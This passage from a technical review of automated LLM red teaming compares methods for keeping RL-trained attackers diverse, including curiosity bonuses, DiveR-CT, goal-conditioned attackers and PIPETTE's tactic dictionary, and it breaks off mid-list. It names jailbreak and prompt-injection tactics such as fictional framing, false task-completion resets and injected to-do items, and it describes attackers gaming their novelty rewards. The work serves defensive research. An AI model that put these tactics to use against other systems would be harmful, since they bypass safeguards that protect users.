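Part of the fall in diversity comes from the attacks getting longer. They grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer attacks were closer together in embedding space even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retained diversity was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length may account for about a fifth of the fall.

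Tava's program sorted successful attacks into seven families by their similarity to short descriptions. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. But the third run ended with four families at 17–32% each, so it would have looked diverse by strategy labels alone, even though it had lost as much embedding distance as the other runs.

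The stated confidence intervals are probably too narrow because Tava stopped training after seeing values below the threshold. The agreement between three seeds is better evidence, although all three used the same requests, models and judge.

### Looking for the cause

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) compared three new runs with the same models and seed: ordinary co-training, training against a frozen target, and co-training with the attacker's learning rate halved. The success rates below cover all attacks on the 26 test requests, measured against the original target.

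| | Co-training | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained diversity, update 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retained diversity, update 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks, update 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks, update 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The frozen-target and co-training runs had converged by update 24. The run with half the learning rate kept more variety, but its attacks were less successful.

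Tava considered six possible causes:

- The target's training might leave fewer attacks that work. But the attacker narrowed against a frozen target too, and sooner.
- Each update used at most 512 attacks, and this selection might have been skewed. But the selected attacks were as varied as the full set.
- A few very large updates might have pushed the attacker into a narrow range. But the run with half the learning rate had only small updates and still lost 30% of its variety.
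- The measure might have reacted to length. Adjusting for length raised the values at update 24 to 0.68 for co-training, 0.57 for the frozen target and 0.84 for half the learning rate, so length explains only part of the loss.
- Some attacks might work better than others on this target and judge, whatever the training does.
- The reward might make successful attacks more common in each round.

Tava thinks the last two work together, with the reward amplifying an advantage that some attacks have. Successful attacks were more alike than the attacker's output as a whole, so training reinforces a set that is already narrower. The average distance between successful attacks was 70–93% of the distance between all valid attacks, and it was smaller at all 72 updates of the three earlier runs.

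Attacks were also more likely to succeed if they resembled earlier successful ones. Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same request from the previous update. In updates 2–12, if the earlier attack had succeeded, the new one succeeded 13–14 percentage points more often than other attacks. This advantage was about the same in all three runs and didn't shrink noticeably when the target had just been updated. However, each target update was light, at about 12 optimization steps, and a heavier one might disrupt the pattern.

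At each update, Tava identified the most common four-word opening among the attacks. From update 7 on, attacks with this opening succeeded 5–16 percentage points more often than the rest. In the co-training run, their share rose from 7–16% during updates 7–11 to 83–88% during updates 21–24. Near the end, they succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. The attacker had nearly abandoned attacks that still worked about half the time. This is expected from the KL optimum, since at β = 0.05 a reward gap of 0.10 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward attack by about seven.

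Measures of wording did not detect these changes. The overlap in three-word sequences between attacks on the same request hardly changed in any run, even as embedding distance fell, because the attacks shared an opening and a general approach but otherwise still varied in wording. A developer who relied on Self-BLEU would probably not have noticed the attacks becoming more alike. In one of the earlier runs, the Gini–Simpson index of the strategy families even improved, from 0.60 to 0.72, while attacks within the same family became more similar.

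Lucky early successes don't fully explain the narrowing either. In the three earlier runs, groups with a single success supplied 45–66% of the positive advantage at first but less than 8% by the end, and the attackers kept narrowing.

The evidence that co-training delays narrowing is weak, because the comparison used only one run per condition. The co-training and frozen-target runs had identical settings until after update 2, but their retained diversity already differed by 0.16 by then. The frozen-target run also had much larger early updates. The co-training run's retained diversity of 0.891 at update 12 was unusually high, since the three earlier co-training runs were at 0.70–0.76 at that update. The evidence is stronger that an attacker can narrow without any change in the target.

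Tava did not change the reward or measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more probable, so the proposed cause remains an inference. The plan covered only the first 12 updates, so the results from later updates are exploratory. All the distances were computed with one encoder, and the HarmBench classifier was the only judge of success. If it tends to flag harmless replies to fictional requests, the attacker may have settled on attacks that the classifier wrongly counts as successful.

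### When a narrow attacker is good enough

A narrow attacker finds the same weakness repeatedly, so if the developer repairs it, the attacker's success rate may fall to almost nothing while other weaknesses remain. Lochab and colleagues prove that when some successful attacks may stop working and it is unknown which, spreading attempts equally over all of them retains the most success in the worst case. Suppose five attack families all work and a repair blocks one. An attacker that uses them equally keeps 80% of its successes, while one that uses a single family 90% of the time keeps only 10% if the repair blocks that family.

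A narrow range of attacks also makes the repair less effective when the target trains on the attacker's output. In Tava's co-training run, hypothetical framing rose from 16% to 56% of the attacks in the target's training data over the first six rounds, leaving fewer and fewer examples of other attacks. After such a repair, a low success rate for the same attacker is weak evidence that the target resists other attacks.

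Narrowing does no harm when one working attack is enough to answer the question, such as whether anyone can break a defense at all, or whether an old weakness has returned in a new version of the model. Developers can also use a narrow attacker to measure how many goals a known trick can achieve. But testing how many kinds of attack a target resists requires varied attacks.

Tava's first study gives only limited support for pooling attacks from several narrow attackers to get that variety. Chance partly decides which attack wins, but hypothetical framing was the largest attack family at the end of all three runs, with 79%, 63% and 32% of successes. More seeds with the same reward may therefore mostly find the same attack again.

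## Rewarding attacks that are new

A developer can add a novelty bonus to the reward instead of training more attackers with the same reward. The bonus is high for an attack unlike the earlier ones and falls as the attacker repeats that attack. The idea comes from work on curiosity in reinforcement learning.

### Curiosity as a reward

In some tasks the reward is so rare that a program acting at random almost never earns it. Curiosity methods add a second reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of red-team training methods, describes several versions. Some train a network to predict what will happen next and reward the learner where the predictions are poor. Others reward an even spread over possible situations, or learning distinct skills. Red-teaming bonuses usually compare each attack with a record of earlier ones, and they don't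 depend on the judge.

Such a bonus suits red teaming because it makes a known success worth less. Suppose the bonus is minus the average cosine similarity between an attack and 100 earlier ones. Attack A has a success score of 0.9, and each new attack scores only 0.5. Copies of A have a similarity of 1 to each other, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.1. If n of the 100 earlier attacks are copies of A, its total reward is

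0.9 − ( n · 1 + (100 − n) · 0.1 ) / 100 = 0.8 − 0.009n

and a new attack's total reward is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

| Copies of A among 100 earlier attacks | Total reward for A | Total reward for a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 45 | 0.395 | 0.40 |
| 90 | −0.01 | 0.40 |

From the 45th copy on, training favors the new attack, although it is much worse at causing failures. If the attacker then repeats the new attack, it loses its bonus too.

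### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Hong and colleagues added an entropy bonus and two novelty bonuses to the usual objective:

maximize over π:  E[ R(y) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) − λ_E log π(x | z) + λ_S B_S(x) + λ_C B_C(x) ]

The term −log π(x | z) averages to the attacker's entropy. The novelty bonuses compare attack x with X, the set of all attacks written so far in the run:

- B_S is minus the Self-BLEU score of x against X.
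- B_C is minus the average cosine similarity between the embedding of x and the embeddings of the attacks in X. (The published formula shows a sum, but the paper gives the term the same range as R(y), which requires an average.)

The weights were 0.01 for entropy, 1.0 for each novelty bonus and 0.001 for the KL penalty. The attacker was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, trained with PPO.

The team tested it on two tasks, with three random seeds each. In text continuation, the attacker added a few words to the first four words of a movie review, and the target continued the text. The target was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on movie reviews. In instruction following, the attacker read three ordinary instructions and wrote a fourth for the target, which was either a GPT-2 model or the 7-billion-parameter Dolly. A hate-speech classifier scored the replies. The instruction-following runs also had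 a penalty for gibberish.

The four baselines were zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting, ordinary reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning with Casper and colleagues' bonus for varied replies from the target. In text continuation, the curiosity method succeeded about as often as the other trained attackers and produced more varied attacks. In instruction following, it also succeeded more often than every baseline. Hong and colleagues think that successful attacks are harder to find in this task and that exploration therefore helps more.

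Rewarding varied replies was a poor substitute for rewarding varied attacks. In the published sample attacks on Dolly, eight of the nine from the baseline that rewarded varied replies are nearly the same question, which happened to draw a different answer each time. The nine from the curiosity method differ much more in wording, but five are about sex. Some also stop mid-sentence, which exploits Dolly's tendency to continue a text instead of answering it.

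These results cover all the attacks from a run (100,000 in text continuation and 40,000 in instruction following), not just those the finished attacker writes. The attacker doesn't take the history X as input and adapts to it only through changes in its weights, so the finished attacker may write only the kinds of attacks that were new near the end of training. Developers who use a novelty bonus have reason to keep the full log of attacks as well as the final model.

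### Why an entropy bonus isn't enough

An entropy bonus rewards the attacker for being unpredictable in the current round, regardless of what it wrote in earlier rounds. So an attacker that samples evenly from the same few attacks gets the same bonus in the thousandth round as in the first.

The attacker can also earn a high entropy bonus by varying words that don't matter. Suppose an attack has ten places where any of four words would do. Choosing among them at random gives over a million texts and an entropy of 10 × ln 4, or 13.9, but all of those texts are the same attack. An attacker that chooses evenly among eight completely different attacks, each with fixed wording, has an entropy of only ln 8, or 2.1.

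Hong and colleagues tested the terms separately in ablations, and the results support this. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised the success rate and the variety in embeddings, but did not change the variety measured by Self-BLEU. The Self-BLEU bonus raised both kinds of variety. All three bonuses together gave the most variety, with a similar success rate. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0, which makes the attacker's choice of words more random, helped much less than the full method.

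A large entropy weight can also overwhelm the reward for success. If each token in a 20-token attack has a probability of about 13.5%, −log π is about 40. At a weight of 0.01, this adds 0.4 to the reward, but at 1.0 it adds 40, while a full success adds only 1. The success rate fell considerably when the team set the weight to 1.0.

### The Llama 2 test

Hong and colleagues then trained the attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies. Meta had reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a fixed set of prompts. The curiosity method found 196 prompts whose replies the same toxicity classifier flagged. In a pilot study, 16 people, including some of the authors, tried 100 prompts in total and found none.

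This is weak evidence that the attacker got the model to produce harmful replies. All four replies in the paper's main examples are harmless. One, which the classifier rated 94% likely to be toxic, is a polite explanation that a language model can't become a doctor. At least in these cases, the attacker had probably found errors in the classifier.

The human comparison is also too small. If this run was as long as the other instruction-following runs, the attacker had 196 successes in 40,000 attempts, a rate of about 0.5%. At that rate, 100 attempts have a 61% chance of producing no successes, so the people may have been just as good as the attacker.

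### DiveR-CT: harm as a threshold

The curiosity method still rewards the attacker for making a toxic reply more toxic. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, argue that this is the wrong aim, since a red team has little reason to prefer a reply with a toxicity score of 0.96 to one with 0.83. The scores come from an imperfect classifier, and a person might rank the two replies the other way round. Their method, DiveR-CT, therefore maximizes novelty and requires only enough harm:

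maximize over π:  E[ N(x) ]  subject to  E[ h(y) ] ≥ d

Here N(x) combines the entropy and novelty bonuses with the KL penalty, h(y) is the classifier's probability that the reply is toxic, and d is the threshold. A second constraint limits gibberish. During training, the algorithm solves

max over π, min over w ≥ 0:  E[ N(x) ] + w · ( E[ h(y) ] − d )

The multiplier w sets how heavily harm counts, and the algorithm adjusts it after each batch. When average toxicity is below the threshold d, w rises and training concentrates on harm, and when it is above d, w falls and training concentrates on novelty. As a result, average toxicity swings around d. Zhao and colleagues believe these swings help the attacker abandon old attacks, but they did not test this.

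The constraint applies to the average, so individual attacks can fall below the threshold. With d = 0.7, an attacker can satisfy it if 70% of its attacks draw blatantly toxic replies and the other 30% draw harmless ones. The measured success rates were close to the thresholds, at 48.5%, 68.6% and 86.9% for d = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

### Comparing with the nearest attacks

DiveR-CT also changes the embedding bonus. In the curiosity method, the bonus depends on an average over all past attacks, so each new attack affects it less as the history grows. Zhao and colleagues show that if the attacker nearly repeats its last attack after t earlier ones, the bonus can fall by at most about 2/(t + 1), which is 0.00002 after 100,000 attacks. An attack unlike the rest of the history therefore keeps its high bonus through many repetitions.

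In the example above, if the attacker discovered A after 100,000 other attacks, it could repeat A 80,000 times before a new attack earned more. DiveR-CT instead averages the similarity over only the 16 most similar earlier attacks. Suppose that average is 0.4 for both A and a new attack. After m copies of A (up to 16), A's total reward is 0.9 − (0.4 + 0.0375m), compared with 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the new attack. The new attack therefore earns more after 11 copies.

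### How much DiveR-CT improved

In the main experiment, the attacker and target were both copies of a GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions. Each run produced 512,000 attacks, and each setting was run with three seeds. Variety can be compared fairly only at similar success rates, so Zhao and colleagues lowered the weight on harm in the curiosity method to match DiveR-CT's lower thresholds. In the table, variety in wording is 1 minus Self-BLEU. The Vendi score, which is scaled, estimates the effective number of different attacks in a sample. Higher values mean more variety in all three columns.

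| Method | Success rate | Variety in wording | Embedding distance | Vendi score (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, d = 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, d = 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, d = 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

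Adding any novelty bonus made a much larger difference than switching from the curiosity method to DiveR-CT. DiveR-CT's advantage is clear in the Vendi score, but its gains in embedding distance are about as large as the variation between seeds.

The threshold probably contributed more than the nearest neighbors did. At d = 0.7, DiveR-CT had a Vendi score of 0.117 when it compared each attack with the whole history and 0.123 when it used 16 neighbors, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Adding the neighbors to the curiosity method raised its score from 0.083 to 0.102 at roughly similar success rates, but the score varied almost as much between seeds.

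The threshold also reduced exploitation of the judge. When Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a classifier not used in training, the success rate of ordinary reinforcement learning fell sharply. DiveR-CT did better than the curiosity method on this second classifier at all three levels.

The researchers then fine-tuned the target to refuse the successful attacks from each method. Training on DiveR-CT's attacks made the target most resistant to three outside sets of attacks, without harming its general ability. This suggests that more varied attacks are more useful for making a model resistant, though the target was very small and the researchers did not report how often it refused harmless requests.

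Results against stronger targets are less convincing. With the default weights, the curiosity method's success rate dropped sharply against Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while DiveR-CT kept a higher success rate and more variety. But none of the published sample replies from these two models looks harmful. Most are refusals, jokes or plain explanations that the classifier scored as toxic. The team also cut replies off after 20 tokens, so the classifier scored only their openings. The attackers may mainly have found different ways to make the classifier flag harmless replies.

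### Earning the bonus cheaply

An attacker can make an old attack look new by padding it. If it adds 36 words of fresh but irrelevant text to a 12-word attack, only about a quarter of the word sequences repeat, and the embedding changes too. A gibberish filter will miss fluent padding. Beutel and colleagues found that attackers could raise their diversity this way, so they penalized length and multiplied the reward terms instead of adding them. A strict length limit also helps. DiveR-CT limited attacks to 50 tokens, and attacks became shorter during training with all the methods.

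Rewording an old attack is another easy way to make it count as new, as it was for the attackers in *PIPETTE*. An embedding bonus rewards synonyms less, but the attacker can still earn it by using the same trick on a new subject. Zhao and colleagues give ten sample attacks from each method in their main experiment. Eight of the ten from the curiosity method are yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether some group has a bad trait, and five of the ten from DiveR-CT ask for humor or satire. Beutel and colleagues also thought attacks from the curiosity method looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

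The weights can also cause the opposite problem. In the example with 100 earlier attacks, a novelty weight of 0.3 is too low for a new attack ever to earn more than A. With a weight of 2, the new attack earns more once copies of A make up 22% of the history, but beyond 50%, even a new attack that never succeeds earns more than A. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the right weight may depend on the model and task, though they used the same weights throughout. DiveR-CT adjusts the weight on harm automatically, but the developer still has to choose the threshold, the novelty weights and how fast the multiplier changes.

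### A later comparison

Zheng and colleagues ran five methods, including ordinary reinforcement learning, the curiosity method and DiveR-CT, on the same PPO implementation, because small differences in code can change the results of reinforcement learning. They scored each attack's diversity after training, against the complete record of attacks, because an attack scored early in a run looks newer when there are fewer others to compare it with. They also excluded gibberish and combined toxicity and diversity into one score.

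DiveR-CT did better than the curiosity method, which supports the original result. However, none of the five methods scored above 0.5 on the combined measure. CALM, which gives a novelty bonus at every token, did about as well as the methods that reward the whole attack. Zheng and colleagues' variant of DiveR-CT scored highest on text continuation, but its bonus was the benchmark's own diversity score, so it was trained directly to raise part of the score it was judged on.

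They also call the KL penalty essential, but their ablation doesn't support this. Removing the penalty from the curiosity method made little difference, and performance fell substantially only when they also removed the LoRA adapter.

The attacker and target in these comparisons were both GPT-2, and attacks could be only ten tokens long. The ranking may not hold for current attackers, which are much larger and can write whole documents. Tava cites the curiosity method as a way to reward variety directly but did not test it, so it is unclear whether a novelty bonus would have prevented the narrowing in those larger models.

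## Spreading attacks over goals and tactics

A novelty bonus rewards any difference its measure can detect, but some differences matter more to a red team than others. Attacks can differ in their goal (the failure they try to cause), their tactic (how they try to cause it) and their wording. Beutel and colleagues describe two attacks that ask about different crimes, each in the form of a satirical newspaper column. The goals and most of the words differ, but the tactic is the same.

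| Ten attacks | Goals | Wordings | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten crimes, each as a scene in a novel | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| One crime, in ten versions of the same scene | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| One crime, as fiction, as a translation task and in eight other ways | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Attacks with varied goals show which harms an attacker can cause, and attacks with varied tactics show how many separate weaknesses the developer has to fix. Attacks that differ only in wording show little more than whether a fix depends on exact phrases.

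Training attackers on more goals doesn't automatically make their tactics more varied. Tava's attackers trained on 96 goals but came to use much the same approach for all of them. The average embedding distance between attacks on different goals fell from 0.232 to 0.136 with co-training and to 0.124 against the frozen target.

### Goals with their own success criteria

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI first use a language model to generate many goals, then use reinforcement learning to train an attacker to reach them. Each goal consists of an instruction for the attacker and a criterion for the judge.

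For prompt injection, the team gave GPT-4 Turbo a few examples and asked for 200 more, all different. In one pair, the instruction is to persuade the user to exercise daily, and the criterion is that the reply "urges daily exercise". Other requests asked for phrases to repeat, questions to answer, links or images to include, and styles to write in. For jailbreaks, a model turned attacks from an existing Anthropic data set into pairs. Its instructions called for specific criteria, such as explaining how to embezzle money rather than how to commit a crime, because a vague criterion would let the same reply satisfy many goals. The criterion in one of the team's own examples is too loose. The goal is to get a particular senator's address, but any reply that gives an address would pass, even if the address is invented.

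The judge turns the criterion into a yes-or-no question about the target's reply, and the reward is the probability of "yes". For injections, this probability is the only measure of success. For jailbreaks, the team averaged it with the score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier for harmful text.

The attacker's prompt also contains a simple example attack for the goal. The examples rarely work, but they differ from one another because the goals do. A similarity term in the reward keeps the attacker's first attempt close to its example:

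1 / (1 + exp( −10 (s − 0.75) ))

where s is the cosine similarity between the attack and the example. The term is 0.27 when s is 0.65, 0.5 when s is 0.75 and 0.73 when s is 0.85. In a jailbreak test with one run per setting, this term raised diversity considerably, while the separate criteria did not. But staying close to an example preserves differences between goals and does nothing to vary the tactic.

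### A different style on each attempt

To vary the tactic, the attacker makes five attempts at each goal during training. Before each new attempt, it receives its earlier ones, along with whether they succeeded and whether they were too similar to each other. From the second attempt on, the reward includes a diversity term, which is one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. This term is multiplied by the reward's other terms, which include a length penalty. Each attempt is credited only with its own reward, so the attacker doesn't learn to plan a whole sequence.

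The program rescales the diversity term within each batch so that an attack of average novelty always gets 0.5. This keeps the term from vanishing, but the average reward for diversity therefore barely changes if all the attacks in a batch become more alike.

With ordinary embeddings, the attacker could earn the diversity reward by changing the subject. Beutel and colleagues therefore remove the part of each embedding that relates to the goal. They take the example attacks for all goals in the batch and use a QR decomposition to find perpendicular directions that span their embeddings. These directions form the columns of a matrix Q. The rest of the embedding is

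φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P,  with P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ

where φ(p) is the embedding of attack p, written as a row, and φ(p)P is its projection onto the goal directions.

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions and the examples for two goals are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both examples lie on the horizontal axis, so an attack's projection is its horizontal part, and subtracting the projection leaves the vertical part. For example, (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0, 0.6).

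| Pair of attacks | Embeddings | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tactic, different goals | (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.28 | 1 |
| Different tactics, same goal | (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 | −1 |

Before the subtraction, changing the goal earns a diversity reward of 1.28 and changing the tactic earns 0.72. Afterwards, changing the goal earns 0 and changing the tactic earns 2. Real embeddings keep many directions after the subtraction, so the similarities are rarely this extreme.

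The method assumes that goal and style occupy separate directions, but the example attacks also have a style, so the subtraction removes some style along with the goal. Each additional independent example removes one more direction, so a very large batch could leave little to compare.

### Results for injections and jailbreaks

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old. The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training. The team trained each method three times and gave every attacker ten attempts at each test goal. The tables average over those attempts, and ± shows the spread between runs.

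The injection attackers trained on 4,664 goals, with the attacks planted in web pages. They were tested on 1,102 other goals, with the attacks planted in the results of function calls.

| Injection method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| RL with criteria and similarity term | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.10 |
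| Repeated attempts | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.42 ± 0.04 |
| Repeated attempts, style only | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |

Most of the improvement in success came from training on the generated goals. The differences in style diversity between the three trained methods are within the variation between runs. A clearer benefit of training with repeated attempts is that the attacks became more varied over the ten attempts, which did not happen with the single-attempt method.

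The jailbreak attackers trained on 5,000 goals and were tested on 654 others. The success column uses the Moderation API alone. The last column uses the criterion for each goal, and the team didn't report that result for the untrained attacker.

| Jailbreak method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success | Success on the specific goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 | – |
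| Plain RL | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Curiosity | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.01 |
| RL with criteria and similarity term | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Repeated attempts | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Repeated attempts, style only | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.03 |

By the general measure, the full method balanced diversity and success well, with nearly ten times the style diversity of plain RL and a success rate of 79%. However, it reached the goal it was given only 3% of the time. In one published sample, the goal was to justify running someone over with a car, but the attacker's tenth attempt asked about tax fraud.

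The reward partly explains this, because a reply that the Moderation API scores at 1 earns half the success reward even if it has nothing to do with the goal, and the same attack can produce such a reply for many goals. Adding repeated attempts lowered success on the specific goal from 15% to 3%, perhaps because changing the subject was an easy way to write something different. The 79% therefore can't show which of the 654 harms the target is vulnerable to. The injection results are better evidence that one attacker can serve many goals, because the criterion was the only measure of success there, but most of those goals were harmless, such as naming the capital of Australia.

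The comparison with the curiosity method is also uncertain. Its three runs averaged 0.69 with a spread of 0.42, which suggests that at least one mostly failed. All the attackers wrote their most probable text at each step instead of sampling, which probably reduced variety most for methods that hadn't trained on repeated attempts. Variety wasn't needed to break the target once per goal by the Moderation API's standard, since both plain RL and the repeated-attempt methods reached 100% when counting the best of ten attempts.

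### Rewording that passes for variety

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried two methods for keeping an attacker's choice of tokens unpredictable in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, which introduced AdvGRPO. An adaptive entropy bonus raised diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other method kept token entropy stable but left the attacker's main strategy unchanged. They conclude that the reward needs to measure novelty in strategies instead of tokens.

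*PIPETTE* studied the same problem in two prompt-injection attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith has an entropy bonus. RL-Hammer's developers had tested diversity rewards for differences in word overlap and embeddings, but they reported that the attacker earned these rewards by changing letter case and wording, or by putting irrelevant text in front of the same attack.

Extra successful attacks that only reword known ones should add little when a developer trains the target on them. *PIPETTE* tested this with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B as targets. PISmith broke about twice as many training tasks on Qwen3-4B as RL-Hammer did. But after Qwen3-4B was trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the strongest of three unseen attacks still succeeded on 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. Training on PISmith's attacks also gave the worse result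 in two of the other three comparisons, but each of those three differed by only one or two of the 40 test tasks, so the evidence comes mainly from the one large gap.

### A dictionary of tactics

*PIPETTE* measures tactics more directly by building a dictionary of them:

1. A small language model reads each successful attack and writes one or more records. Each record has a short name for the tactic, the exact passage that carries it out, and an explanation of how the passage redirects the agent that leaves out the particular task.
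2. An encoder turns each explanation into a vector. The attack's own wording therefore matters only if it changes the explanation.
3. An algorithm finds 32 vectors, the dictionary entries, such that a weighted sum of a few entries comes close to each explanation.
4. A language model names and describes each entry, and the program merges entries that are nearly the same.

If the columns of X are the explanation vectors, those of D the dictionary entries and Γ the weights, step 3 minimizes

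½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α Σ |Γ|

The first term measures how badly the entries reproduce the explanations. The second is α times the sum of the absolute weights, which discourages using many entries at once. One entry in the paper covers injections that falsely say the user's task is finished and then reset the agent's instructions. Another covers injections that present the planted task as an item in a to-do list, and a single attack can combine both tactics.

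To score a new attack, the program finds the five dictionary entries with the largest weights in the attack's reconstruction. A language-model grader then rates from 1 to 5 how fully these entries account for the way the attack works. The Explainability Score (ES) is this rating rescaled to 0–1. It is near 1 for a known tactic and near 0 for one the dictionary doesn't cover.

*PIPETTE* used this score to measure how well the dictionary built from each attacker's successes accounted for the held-out ChatInject injections. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, while PISmith's stagnated or declined. A decline can't come from losing tactics, because the collection only grows. *PIPETTE* suggests that repeated attacks came to dominate the dictionary. The score thus depends on how prominent a tactic is in the collection, as well as whether it is present.

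### The coverage reward

*PIPETTE*'s own attacker earns a coverage reward of

success × (1 − ES)

where success is 1 or 0. Failed attacks earn nothing for being unusual. Every 25 training steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary, keeping the old records and adding new ones with an ES below 0.5. If it never rebuilt the dictionary, the attacker could repeat one new tactic indefinitely, and if it dropped the old records, the attacker could go back to old tactics. The attacker writes 72 attacks per step, so it can still repeat a new tactic for up to 1,800 attacks before the dictionary catches up.

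The grader divides a tactic into components and gives critical ones twice the weight of minor ones. Suppose a tactic has two critical components and one minor one, for a total weight of 5. If the dictionary covers one critical component and the minor one, coverage is 60%. The grader rates this 2, then lowers the rating to 1 because the dictionary lacks a critical component. The ES is then 0, so combining a known idea with a new one earns the full coverage reward. If the dictionary lacks only the minor component, the rating is 3 and the coverage reward is 0.5. An attacker might therefore earn half the coverage reward by adding something unimportant to a known tactic, if the grader counts the addition as a component.

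Coverage is one of three rewards, along with success and a check of the output format. *PIPETTE* normalizes each reward separately within a group before adding them, as AdvGRPO does. Suppose three of six attacks succeed, one with a coverage reward of 0.5 and the others with 0. With *PIPETTE*'s weights of 1 for success and 0.5 for coverage, and the same format reward for all six, the advantages are:

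| Attack | Add rewards, then normalize | Normalize each, then add |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a new tactic | 1.29 | 2.12 |
| Success with a known tactic | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Failure | −0.99 | −1.22 |

Separate normalization gives the new tactic a much larger advantage over the known one. It also increases the effect of the grader's mistakes, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies even small differences in coverage. If all six attacks succeed, a single mistaken rating can determine the direction of the group's update.

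### What the coverage reward improved

The attacker trained with this reward reached an ES of about 0.60 on ChatInject with Qwen3-4B and 0.77 with Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of 560 training tasks that each attacker broke at least once, the number of successful attacks it collected, and the success rate of the strongest unseen attack after the target had trained on those attacks by either reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

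| Target and attacker | Training tasks broken | Attacks collected | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, *PIPETTE* | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, *PIPETTE* | 41.1% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

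*PIPETTE*'s attacks produced the most resistant target in all four comparisons, by three to six of the 40 test tasks. This result is more persuasive than the ES alone, because the agent benchmark's own program checked whether each attack succeeded. The ES relies on a grader that, as *PIPETTE* acknowledges, nobody has validated against human labels.

The results don't isolate the effect of the coverage reward, however. *PIPETTE*'s attacker worked on 12 tasks per step and the other two on four, so it had more chances to break a new task. It also collected more attacks. The paper doesn't report a run with the same settings but no coverage reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed.

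### Two ideas of what a tactic is

Beutel and colleagues treat whatever remains in the text's embedding after the goal has been removed as the tactic. This approach takes little computation and can detect differences that nobody has named. But it counts a change in tone as much as a change in method. In the published injection samples, later attempts from the full method often add slang or a cheerful sign-off while still simply asking for the extra content.

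Their reward also compares only attempts at the same goal, so the attacker can use the same series of styles for every goal. The samples suggest it did. All seven first attempts are polite requests, and six of the seven tenth attempts are commands that begin with the same two words.

*PIPETTE* defines a tactic as a mechanism that a language model can describe in a sentence and assemble from at most 32 parts. Changes in tone should earn little reward, and a tactic found on one goal becomes less valuable on all the others. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model that writes the records may misdescribe or miss an unfamiliar mechanism. Auto-RT takes a third approach: the attacker itself writes the general strategy, and another model turns it into an attack.

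The dictionary is better for collecting attacks to train a target on, if the attacker succeeds often enough to fill it. The style measure suits smaller runs, or failures whose mechanism is hard to describe. *PIPETTE* didn't test the style measure, so there is no direct comparison.

### Checking tactics by reading samples

Since each automatic measure can mistake something else for a new tactic, a developer should also read some of the attacks. The following procedure combines ideas from these papers:

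1. Draw 100 confirmed successes at random, five from each of 20 goals, and do the same for an earlier version of the attacker. A tactic behind 3% of the successes has about a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 100. Choosing the most interesting attacks instead would exaggerate the variety.
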